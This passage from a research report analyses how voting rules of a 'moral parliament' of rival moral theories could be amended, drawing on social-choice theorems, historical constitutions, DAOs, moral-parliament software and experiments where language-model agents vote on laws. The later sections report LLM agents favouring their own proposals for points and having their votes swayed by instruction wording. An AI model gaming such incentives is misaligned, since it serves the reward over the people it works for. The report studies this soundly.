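A winning coalition is minimal if the loss of any single member would stop it from winning. Hermida-Rivera calls a rule stable if no minimal winning coalition could switch to another rule that made at least one of its members better off and none worse off. He proves that a rule with a single minimal winning coalition is always stable, and that every stable rule gives somebody a veto. Among equal voters, simple majority with a two-thirds amendment rule is not stable, because nobody has a veto over amendments.

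Hermida-Rivera also requires the amendment rule itself to withstand amendment. Otherwise a coalition could weaken the amendment rule first and then change the ordinary rule, as A's delegates did earlier to exploit the one-step delegates from C. He reports that Kultti and Miettinen studied constitutions with any number of layers, each governing changes to the one below. The self-stable ones generally use the same rule from the second layer up, so a third layer adds little.

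Gafni's voters want to maximise the chance that decisions go their way. In his central case, each voter is equally likely to favour or oppose any motion, and an indifferent voter may vote either way. The only rules that then survive are dictatorship, a rule under which no motion ever passes, and a rule that always does the opposite of what one particular voter votes for. That voter can get her way by voting against her own wishes, so Gafni treats the third kind as a disguised dictatorship. A series of valid amendments can turn any other rule into a dictatorship.

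Three voters who start with simple majority can end up with a dictator in two steps. First, someone proposes that either voter 1 or voter 2 may pass any motion alone. Voters 1 and 2 each get their way 75% of the time under either rule, so they are indifferent, and if both vote yes the proposal passes. Voter 1 can then pass a motion alone that makes her dictator.

This series depends on how indifferent voters behave. Gafni shows that if they vote to keep the existing rule, a rule requiring two named voters to agree also survives. So does majority rule among three voters, provided that they share the same forecast of future votes. Any two of them already win whenever they agree, so no change could benefit both.

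### Why the results disagree about unanimity

Hermida-Rivera finds unanimity stable, while Gafni finds it unstable. The next table compares four rules for three voters who are equally likely to favour or oppose each motion. Power is the Banzhaf index used earlier, which divides 100% among the voters.

| Rule | Chance of getting one's way (voters 1, 2, 3) | Share of power |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 62.5%, 62.5%, 62.5% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
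| Any two can pass a motion | 75%, 75%, 75% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Voters 1 and 2 must both agree | 75%, 75%, 50% | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| Voter 1 decides | 100%, 50%, 50% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

Under unanimity, motions often fail even though two of the three voters want them. Voters who care about getting their way would therefore all vote to replace unanimity with majority rule. Voters who care about their share of power would gain nothing from that change. Any rule that gave one of them a larger share would reduce another's, and that voter could veto it.

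The two measures also give opposite results for majority rule. Voters 1 and 2 gain power by excluding voter 3, but they don't get their way more often.

Barbera and Jackson agree with Gafni that identical voters would abandon unanimity as the rule for ordinary decisions. Barbera and Jackson can still recommend it for amendments because the voters in their model don't vote on the amendment rule.

### Which assumptions fit delegates of moral theories

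Delegates who care about outcomes violate Hermida-Rivera's first assumption whenever a compromise is available. In the example parliament, every delegation prefers a rule that always picks m to the proportional lottery without deals. Hermida-Rivera defends the desire for power as reasonable because voters who can't foresee the issues can still tell how much influence each rule gives them. That defence is somewhat convincing for an agent with an open-ended life, but much less so for the delegates of a grant programme who know the list of proposals.

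Gafni's measure is better suited to delegates who care about outcomes, but only if every issue is a yes-or-no question of equal importance. It can't represent a compromise such as m, or a theory on which one issue matters much more than another. His results also assume that voters' preferences are independent. Delegates of the same theory vote together, so the relevant voters are the delegations, and these aren't all independent either, since two versions of utilitarianism will usually agree.

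His voters are also short-sighted, as he acknowledges, and he leaves farsighted voters to later work. In the two-step series above, a farsighted voter 2 would refuse to let voter 1 act alone. Hermida-Rivera mentions that Jeong and Kim studied voters who already know what they want from the decisions themselves, as delegates usually do, and found that many constitutions survive if the voters know only their own preferences. Delegates of moral theories generally know one another's preferences too, so that finding is only partly reassuring.

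The designer can easily settle how to treat indifferent delegates. Delegates who care only about outcomes will often be indifferent between two rules that lead to the same decisions. If the agent counts their ballots as votes for the existing rule, she blocks amendments that nobody has a reason to want.

With that convention, thresholds of 51, 67, 75 and 86 votes are all self-stable in the example parliament under Barbera and Jackson's approach. This assumes that each delegation is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, and that one threshold governs both ordinary decisions and amendments. At 67, A gets its way 87.5% of the time, and B and C 62.5%. At 75, A and B get their way 75% of the time and C 50%. At 86, all three get their way 62.5% of the time. A's delegates always want a threshold of 51, which would let them get their way every time, but they need a partner to change any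 threshold above 55, and no possible partner would gain by helping them. If indifferent delegates voted for change, however, the parliament would replace 86 with 67, because B and C do equally well under both.

None of these theorems covers lotteries, because they all assume that a given set of ballots always produces the same result. Under the proportional lottery, any motion with some support might pass. If a rule is self-stable only when no rival could ever win, the lottery is self-stable only if it is every delegate's favourite rule. It is more useful to ask how long the lottery would last, which depends on how likely each amendment is to pass and how often delegates can try.

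### Choosing a threshold for the example parliament

Amendments can require a vote threshold even if the lottery settles ordinary decisions. If A, B and C hold 55, 30 and 15 seats, A's delegates can pass an amendment alone when the threshold is 55 votes or fewer. They need B or C when it is 56 to 70, and B when it is 71 to 85. Above 85, all three delegations must agree.

Suppose the delegates expect no deals on ordinary decisions, so the present rules are worth 0.55 to A, 0.30 to B and 0.15 to C. A's delegates make one final offer of a permanent rule that picks a with probability t and m otherwise. A delegation accepts if the new rule is worth at least as much to it as the present rules. If an amendment needs 67 votes, A's delegates make the offer to C's, who would accept a higher t than B's would. C's delegates accept as long as 0.7(1 − t) is at least 0.15, so t can be as high as about 0.79.

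| Votes needed to amend | Whose support A needs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | nobody's | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 67 | B's or C's | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 75 | B's | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 86 | B's and C's | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With a two-thirds threshold, B's delegates lose half their payoff because A and C can pass the amendment without them. Raising the threshold to three quarters restores B's payoff and doubles C's, because picking m more often benefits both equally.

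Raising the threshold again to 86 matters only if A and B find an option that benefits them at C's expense. Suppose an option were worth 0.8 to each of them and nothing to C. A and B could then use their 85 votes to choose it permanently, even if all three delegations had a working deal on m. Only a threshold above 85 would protect C. If no such option exists, a working deal on m is safe at any threshold above 55, because no mixture of the four original options gives A more than 0.7 without giving every possible partner less.

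The drawback of a high threshold is that C's 15 delegates can block improvements. If the parliament uses the lottery without deals and someone proposes always choosing m, C's delegates could refuse until they got a rule that sometimes picked c. They could push this until A's payoff fell to its current 0.55, which would leave B with 0.55 and C with 0.76. Here the veto gains C at most 0.06 more than the proposal offered, but repeated refusals could waste a lot of time.

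High thresholds can also backfire over time. *Endogenous Property Rights* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2013) challenges the common view that more checks and balances protect people better from having their wealth taken. In its dynamic model, adding veto players or requiring a larger majority for redistribution can weaken that protection. The votes on expulsion had the same problem, so a designer has to test a threshold against each kind of amendment separately.

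### Amending by lottery

An agent who wants every theory to have some chance of changing the rules could keep the lottery for amendments but require a motion to win several draws in a row. With three draws, a motion with 15 seats behind it passes about 0.3% of the time, one with 55 seats about 17% (0.55³), and one with 95 seats about 86%. A unanimous motion always passes.

Unlimited attempts would undo most of this protection when a large delegation backs the motion, as they did with single draws. Limiting the number of attempts would help, and so would raising the requirement after each failure. In the second row of the next table, each failure adds one to the number of wins the motion needs next time.

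| Wins in a row needed | 55 seats, one attempt | 55 seats, ten attempts | 15 seats, one attempt | 15 seats, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always three | 17% | 84% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Three, then one more after each failure | 17% | 32% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The chances in the second row hardly grow after ten attempts, even if the delegates can keep trying for ever, because each new attempt adds so little.

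This also strengthens the threat to end the deal on m for good if A's motion for majority rule fails. That threat couldn't deter A's delegates when the motion needed only one draw. If the motion needs three wins and they can try only once, they expect 0.17 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.55, or about 0.62 per decision. The deal gives them 0.7, so they would keep it. With the rising requirement and unlimited attempts, they expect just under 0.70, so the threat barely deters them.

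Any such limit needs a way to recognise a repeated motion. A's delegates could propose simple majority one year and "the largest delegation decides" the next, with the same effect. The agent could count each attempt against the delegations that vote for it, whatever its wording. She would then have to treat near-copies of a theory as one delegation, or B's delegates could double their attempts by splitting into two.

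### Delay, credences and entrenched clauses

A threshold fixes the number of votes an amendment needs, but each theory's share of the seats changes with the agent's credences. Suppose she takes a test of theory A that, like the earlier one, is right 80% of the time. A result in favor of A raises its seats from 55 to 83, leaving about 11 for B and 6 for C. A's delegates could then amend alone under a two-thirds or three-quarters threshold, and under an 86-vote threshold they would need only C's support. Given the agent's credences before the test, this result has a 53% chance. A second result against A would return her credence in it to 55%, but by then A's delegates might have passed an amendment freezing the seats.

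A delay helps against amendments that depend on a temporary lead. If an amendment has to pass twice, with another such test between the votes, the chance that A's delegates can pass it alone both times falls from 53% to 37%. A delay also gives the agent time to find out whether someone has tampered with the seats or her evidence. It does nothing against a delegation with a permanent lead, and it keeps a bad rule in place longer, even when everyone wants to replace it.

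The agent could avoid the problem of shifting seats by requiring each amendment to have the consent of a minimum number of delegations as well as a minimum number of votes. If every amendment needed the consent of A's delegation and at least one other, a lucky test result wouldn't let A's delegates act alone. But requiring every delegation's consent would give a theory with 1% credence the same veto as one with 55%. A compromise is to require the consent of every delegation whose theory has had more than, say, 10% credence at any time in the last few years. The 10% threshold is arbitrary, and delegations near it would fight over where to set it.

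An entrenched clause is one that no vote can change. Entrenchment suits the rules that earlier sections found unsafe to put to a vote, including the rule that seats follow credences, the disagreement point, the enforcement of deals and the way the agent counts ballots. It is too strong for rules that the founder may have got wrong, such as the length of a term or the exact threshold, because a mistake in an entrenched clause lasts until the agent intervenes from outside the parliament. She can always do so if the parliament runs in her head. If it runs as software, entrenchment only shifts the power to amend the rules to whoever can edit the code.

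Delegates can also remove a carelessly written entrenchment in two steps. Suppose clause 1 forbids expulsion and clause 2 forbids changes to clause 1. If nothing protects clause 2, the delegates can repeal it and then repeal clause 1. Clause 2 must therefore also forbid changes to itself.

### Whether a rule can authorise its own replacement

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross doubted that an amendment rule could validly apply to itself. In 1969 he discussed the Danish constitution's amendment clause. Suppose a parliament's rule is that an amendment is valid if and only if it gets 67 votes, and the delegates use 67 votes to replace that number with 51. The next amendment gets 55 votes. It is valid under the new rule but invalid under the old one, which is the new rule's only source of authority. Ross thought that a rule cannot follow from a premise that contradicts it.

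His solution was a more basic norm that no vote can change. Under it, people must obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor until it names another, and so on. The American philosopher Peter Suber disagreed in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990). He agreed that self-amendment looks contradictory if law must follow the rules of logical inference. But lawyers and courts accept it in practice, and he concluded that a legal rule's authority rests on that acceptance and not on a deduction. Hermida-Rivera lists Article V of the United States Constitution and Article 108 of the United Nations Charter among the amendment clauses that can amend themselves.

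For software, the logical difficulty is slight. The designer can write the rule so that amendments need 67 votes until an amendment passed with 67 votes changes the number. The old and new rules then apply at different times and don't conflict. She has to state this explicitly, because "only with 67 votes" could also mean that no later rule may ever accept fewer.

Ross's basic norm, which tells people to obey whatever authority legitimately succeeds the last one, is more troubling for a moral parliament than for a state. Citizens may have good reason to follow it, since the alternative could be civil war. The agent follows her parliament because she is unsure which theory is right and thinks its procedure is a reasonable response to that. If the delegates validly replace the procedure with one that always follows A, she is still uncertain but the procedure no longer responds to her uncertainty,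 so the validity of the amendments gives her no reason to accept the change. She can therefore treat an amendment as invalid if it destroys her reason for having a parliament, which amounts to an entrenched clause protecting her uncertainty. She would have to apply that test sparingly, or she would be overruling her delegates whenever she disliked the result.

### Signs that a draft will fail

A designer can check a draft by writing down the seats, listing the amendments each delegation would want, and looking for any of the following.

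- Some group of delegations can pass an amendment but not an ordinary motion.
- Two amendments in a row would pass, and the delegates who voted for the first would regret it after the second.
- One plausible piece of evidence would let a single delegation amend the rules alone.
- A delegation that loses a vote on the rules can try again at no cost, perhaps in different words.
- The ballots of indifferent delegates can carry an amendment.
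- The clause that protects other clauses doesn't protect itself.
- Delegates keep their deals only for fear of a punishment that an amendment could abolish.
- A single small delegation can block the repair of a mistake that harms everyone, and the agent has no way to step in.

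## Evidence from bodies and programs that vote on their own rules

No published test of a self-amending moral parliament seems to exist. Voters, governments and companies amend the rules they vote under, but they don't represent moral theories. A few programs weigh moral theories against each other, but their designers fix the rules. Since 2025, researchers have also let language models write and vote on their own laws. Each of these cases can test only some of the forecasts made so far.

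### Thresholds and vetoes in practice

California's Proposition 39 was the earlier example of an amendment rule that is easier to satisfy than the ordinary rule. Before it passed in 2000, a local school bond or school tax needed two thirds of the vote, but a statewide proposition could change that threshold with a simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered the threshold for school bonds to 55%. It passed with 53.4% of the vote, which would not have been enough to pass a school bond even under the new rule.

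The example parliament would do the same if ordinary motions needed 67 votes and amendments needed 51. A's 55 delegates couldn't pass an ordinary motion alone, but they could lower the ordinary threshold to 55 and then pass any motion they wanted. They would also have a stronger motive than the Californians, because they would know that they would win every later vote, while the Californians couldn't be sure that they would support the next bond in their own district.

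The United States Senate needs 67 of its 100 votes to change its rules. Barbera and Jackson point out that it also needs 60 to end a debate, so its real threshold for ordinary business is 60. In 2013 and 2017, however, bare majorities of senators removed the 60-vote requirement for nominations. They left the written rule unchanged and voted to overturn the presiding officer's interpretation of it, which takes only a simple majority. Delegates in a moral parliament could get around its threshold for changing rules in the same way if they can vote on what a rule means, so the agent should keep that decision for herself.

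Gafni offers two historical cases of voters abandoning unanimity, as his model predicts. One is the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, which all thirteen states had to agree to amend. The current Constitution replaced it once nine states had ratified the new document. But those nine states bypassed the amendment rule in the Articles. An agent can bypass her moral parliament's rules in the same way, but her delegates can't.

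The other case is the European Union, where the Treaty of Lisbon moved many policy areas from unanimity to qualified majority voting. This is better evidence, because the member states made the change by unanimous consent. Each government gave up its own veto to remove the others'. A textbook that Gafni quotes gives the example of Britain's Conservatives, who wanted to liberalise markets but faced other countries' vetoes. Much like delegations, the member states are few, unequal in size and have lasting differences in their aims. But they had many policy areas to trade across, whereas a delegation with 15 seats and one thing to protect would have less reason to give up a veto.

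### Organisations whose votes are for sale

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that governs a blockchain system through a program. Its members hold voting tokens, and a vote can change anything in the program, including the voting method. In form, this is the nearest existing thing to a self-amending parliament with unequal seats. Gafni puts the assets that DAOs manage at over $13.6 billion, and summarises several studies of who controls them:

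- In four large DAOs (Uniswap, Lido, Aave and Compound), the three or four largest token holders could together decide almost every vote.
- In over 7.5% of DAOs, the contributors who develop and maintain the system have majority control. In over 21%, they have decided a vote alone.
- In over 14% of motions, the balance of voting power shifted shortly before the decision.

Gafni offers his theorem that only dictatorships survive as an explanation for this concentration, but the figures support that explanation only weakly. They show that a few people hold most of the tokens, but people can buy tokens or earn them by doing the work, and none of the figures show that members voted to concentrate power. The late shifts are also ambiguous, because someone may buy tokens to capture a vote or because she cares about a proposal and wants a say in it.

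Nobody can buy seats in a moral parliament. The closest equivalent to buying them just before a vote is calling the vote just after a favourable test result. Holding two votes with a delay between them makes this tactic less useful.

Gafni also describes how members could shift voting power without changing the voting rule. They could vote to pay interest on tokens, which would give the largest holders more votes. He thinks ordinary motions like this can make a separate constitution ineffective. In a moral parliament, the equivalent is an ordinary motion about what the agent reads. If 51 delegates can choose a reading list that favours theory A, the agent's credence in A will probably rise, and A will gain seats without an amendment, even if changing the seats directly requires 67 votes.

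### Programs that weigh moral theories under fixed rules

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), trained simple programs on variations of the trolley problem, with a separate reward for each moral theory. In one method, which they call Nash voting (after Nash equilibrium, not Nash's bargaining solution), each theory is a player that learns how to cast votes, and its influence depends on its credence. Under this method, raising the stakes for one theory didn't change the decision, and the players failed to settle on a compromise that suited both theories. The same failure to compromise undoes an unenforced deal on m under the proportional lottery.

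Variance voting is a version of expected choiceworthiness that rescales every theory's scores to have the same spread. It responds to stakes and can choose a compromise. But adding an option that nobody wants can change how a theory's scores are rescaled, and so change the decision. Delegates could exploit this if they were allowed to add options.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has since built the Moral Parliament Tool, a website that divides a budget among charitable projects. The user assigns delegates to each worldview in proportion to her credence in it. A worldview consists of numerical weights for things such as animals, future people and the avoidance of risk. The program scores each project on each worldview, and the user then picks the rule that turns the scores into a budget.

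To see how much the rule matters, Rethink Priorities modelled a parliament on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind. The nine projects covered global health, animal welfare and threats to humanity's survival. My Favourite Theory strongly favoured the projects on threats to survival. Maximising expected choiceworthiness split the money between shrimp welfare and artificial intelligence. Ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the least popular project until one has a majority, favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting spread the money more widely, though standard global health projects got surprisingly little.

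Two other rules spread the budget most widely. In the "moral marketplace", each worldview spends its own share as it likes. The program's version of Nash bargaining starts from the same division and looks for deals that would benefit every worldview. According to Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, it seldom finds any, because each worldview cares most about one group, such as animals, people alive today or future generations, and gives little weight to the groups the others favour. As a rule of thumb, a deal needs a compromise project that is at least half as good as each worldview's favourite. Option m, worth 0.7 to every theory in the example parliament, easily meets that threshold. Because the program seldom finds such compromises, a real parliament may have less to lose than the example parliament when a deal breaks down.

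Factual estimates can affect a moral parliament's decision as much as its decision rule does. Rethink Priorities tried a tenfold increase in the estimated scale of the Cassandra Fund, a project that campaigns for safety laws against existential threats. Expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining then came to favour the project, but approval voting did not. A delegation that supported the project would therefore have more reason to control that estimate under the first two rules than under approval voting.

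### What the delegates would fight over

*Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues, describes a version for public health in which six equally represented worldviews divide a grant against COVID-19. The options are air filters for schools, mask mandates, antivirals for hospitals, research on a new vaccine and outreach for existing vaccines. Maximising expected choiceworthiness puts the whole grant into vaccine research. A Borda vote, which gives a project more points the higher each worldview ranks it, picks vaccine outreach. The moral marketplace funds everything except the mask mandates.

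The table shows what each worldview gets from these three results, as a percentage of what it would get if its favourite project received the whole grant. This report calculated the percentages from the scores that Clatterbuck and colleagues publish. The calculation assumes that a worldview's total for a project is the product of its scores on their six moral dimensions, and that returns don't diminish. On these assumptions, the three rules pick the same winners as in the published results.

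| Worldview | Expected choiceworthiness (vaccine research) | Borda vote (vaccine outreach) | Moral marketplace (four projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Engineer: the health of future societies | 100% | 4% | 42% |
| Utilitarian: the most wellbeing overall | 100% | 89% | 77% |
| Libertarian: people's own choices | 19% | 100% | 49% |
| Redress: making up for past injustice | 51% | 100% | 74% |
| Capabilities: everyone's freedom to flourish | 67% | 67% | 66% |
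| Rule of Rescue: those in most danger now | 1% | 19% | 23% |

If these delegations, equal in size, voted on which rule to use for this grant, the Borda vote would beat expected choiceworthiness and the marketplace, each by four delegations to two. Under simple majority, a parliament that started with either of those rules would switch to the Borda vote and keep it.

The Social Engineer and the Utilitarian both want vaccine research, but if they can't have expected choiceworthiness, the Social Engineer's delegates want the marketplace and the Utilitarian's want the Borda vote. The Capabilities delegates hardly care which rule wins, since the Borda vote is worth only a fraction of a percentage point more to them than expected choiceworthiness. Yet if a change of rule needs a two-thirds majority, their vote is the fourth one required to adopt the Borda vote. They could trade it for a very small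 concession and lose almost nothing.

This is a forecast for one grant, and the worldviews would line up differently on others. It also depends on whether returns to spending diminish, which is set separately from the voting rule. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* repeats the exercise assuming that each extra dollar does less good than the last. Expected choiceworthiness then gives the two vaccine projects only a slight majority of the money. Maximin, which picks the allocation that is best for the least satisfied worldview, changes from a nearly even split to one that leans towards antivirals. Delegates who couldn't change the voting rule might therefore try to change the assumption about returns.

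The rule also affects how much a change in seats matters. When Clatterbuck and colleagues add more Social Engineers and Utilitarians, nearly all the methods favour vaccine research. The bargaining methods respond less, because each minority still controls part of the budget. A delegation that expects to lose seats therefore has a reason to want the marketplace adopted before then.

In all these versions the user picks the rule, and no delegate can propose changing it. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking real participants which methods they find fairest. The answers would at least be evidence about how people choose among rules.

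### Language models that write their own laws

Peter Suber's book on self-amendment includes a game called Nomic, in which changing the rules is a move. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) recounts his warning that a program that tracks the rules would be as hard to write as the game is to play, because every rule change would require changing the program. Anyone who runs a self-amending parliament in software faces the same difficulty.

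Softmax's *Nomic Fable*, an online league for AI players, uses a language model as judge. Three players take turns proposing rule changes and pass them by majority vote, and the judge then applies the whole rulebook on each turn. By default, a die decides who gets a windfall each turn, and passed proposals earn a bonus. The bonus gives players a reason to amend the rules whether or not the amendment is good. The judge could also, in effect, change a rule by misreading it.

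*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) has language models propose and justify legal rules for four dilemmas about AI governance. Each model then votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns its author 10 points and a tie earns 5, so each model has a reason to favor its own rule whatever it contains, like the delegates who care only about power. The laws never take effect, so these votes are poor evidence of how delegates would vote if they had to live with the result.

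In a study summarised in PulseAugur's *LLM societies show mid-scale optimum for collective adaptation*, societies of language models played Nomic. Medium-sized models adopted rules most effectively. Small ones hardly proposed any, and large ones tended towards restrictive voting or gridlock, especially in groups of mixed sizes. A parliament with a language model for each delegation might therefore keep its rules because its delegates seldom agree to anything, which would be little evidence that the rules were good.

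In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents periodically review a written constitution and may propose to add, modify or repeal its rules. They are told to consider whether any agents are being eliminated and how the rules could better balance survival and productivity. The agents therefore share a standard for judging amendments, unlike delegates of rival moral theories.

### Voting to remove a member

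The most detailed experiment, in Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), bears on expulsion. Five language-model agents managed a shared fishery for up to twelve rounds. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round and drops out for good if it runs short with no savings left. Agents may propose laws, written as short computer programs, that limit catches, move resources or remove members. A checker runs each law on a copy of the fishery and shows the voters a preview. If a majority approves, the law applies in every later round. Writing laws as code is another answer to Suber's difficulty, though it works only because Rehm decided in advance what a law can affect.

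When fish were plentiful, letting the agents make laws raised the share of runs that finished without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the gain isn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, the share was 2.5% with laws and zero without. Across all conditions, 16.9% of proposals were laws that named someone to remove, but only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35.4% of proposed catch limits.

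The coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues makes a different prediction. By this report's calculation, five members with one vote each, who all want the largest possible share, would expel exactly one under simple majority. Nobody would help form a group of three, because two of its members would then expel the third. A group of four is stable, because removing anyone takes three votes and would leave that unstable group of three. Four is also the number of agents that the shrunken lake can feed. In the harshest setting, however, 91 of the 118 bills that named victims would have removed two or more members, and only one of the 91 passed. Even the agents that a bill would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time. These agents were either kinder than the model assumes or worse at planning ahead, and we can't tell which from the votes alone.

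When the group started with a reserve of 100 units, proposals to remove members almost disappeared, and ten of forty runs ended with all five members still in the group and nobody starving. This fits the earlier point that delegates with a good compromise have little reason to expel anyone.

Rehm then took one real law and varied when it would remove someone. Approval was 8.3% when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview showed nobody. Two thirds of voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes, so most understood what they were approving. When the ballot also named the future victim, approval fell to 32.6%, mostly because of voters who learned that they would be the victim.

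Delegates built from language models might likewise reject a motion to expel theory C but pass one to expel any theory whose credence later falls below 10%. C's delegates should oppose both, because one bad test result could lower C's credence from 15% to below 10%. For every motion, the software could list which delegations the motion could remove and what evidence would trigger the removal.

Small changes of wording had still larger effects. In the harshest setting, agents approved their own removal 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest. A note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning cut approval for removing another agent by 28 percentage points, while a note that the removed agent would die cut it by only 10. So if a designer told a language model to vote as a utilitarian,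 its votes on the rules might depend as much on the wording of the instruction as on utilitarianism. The designer could test for this by giving several delegates of the same theory differently worded instructions and comparing their votes.

Rehm's agents did not represent moral theories. They had equal votes, and all needed the same fish. They passed laws by majority vote and could not change that rule. Rehm lists constitutional amendment among the things the experiment left untested.
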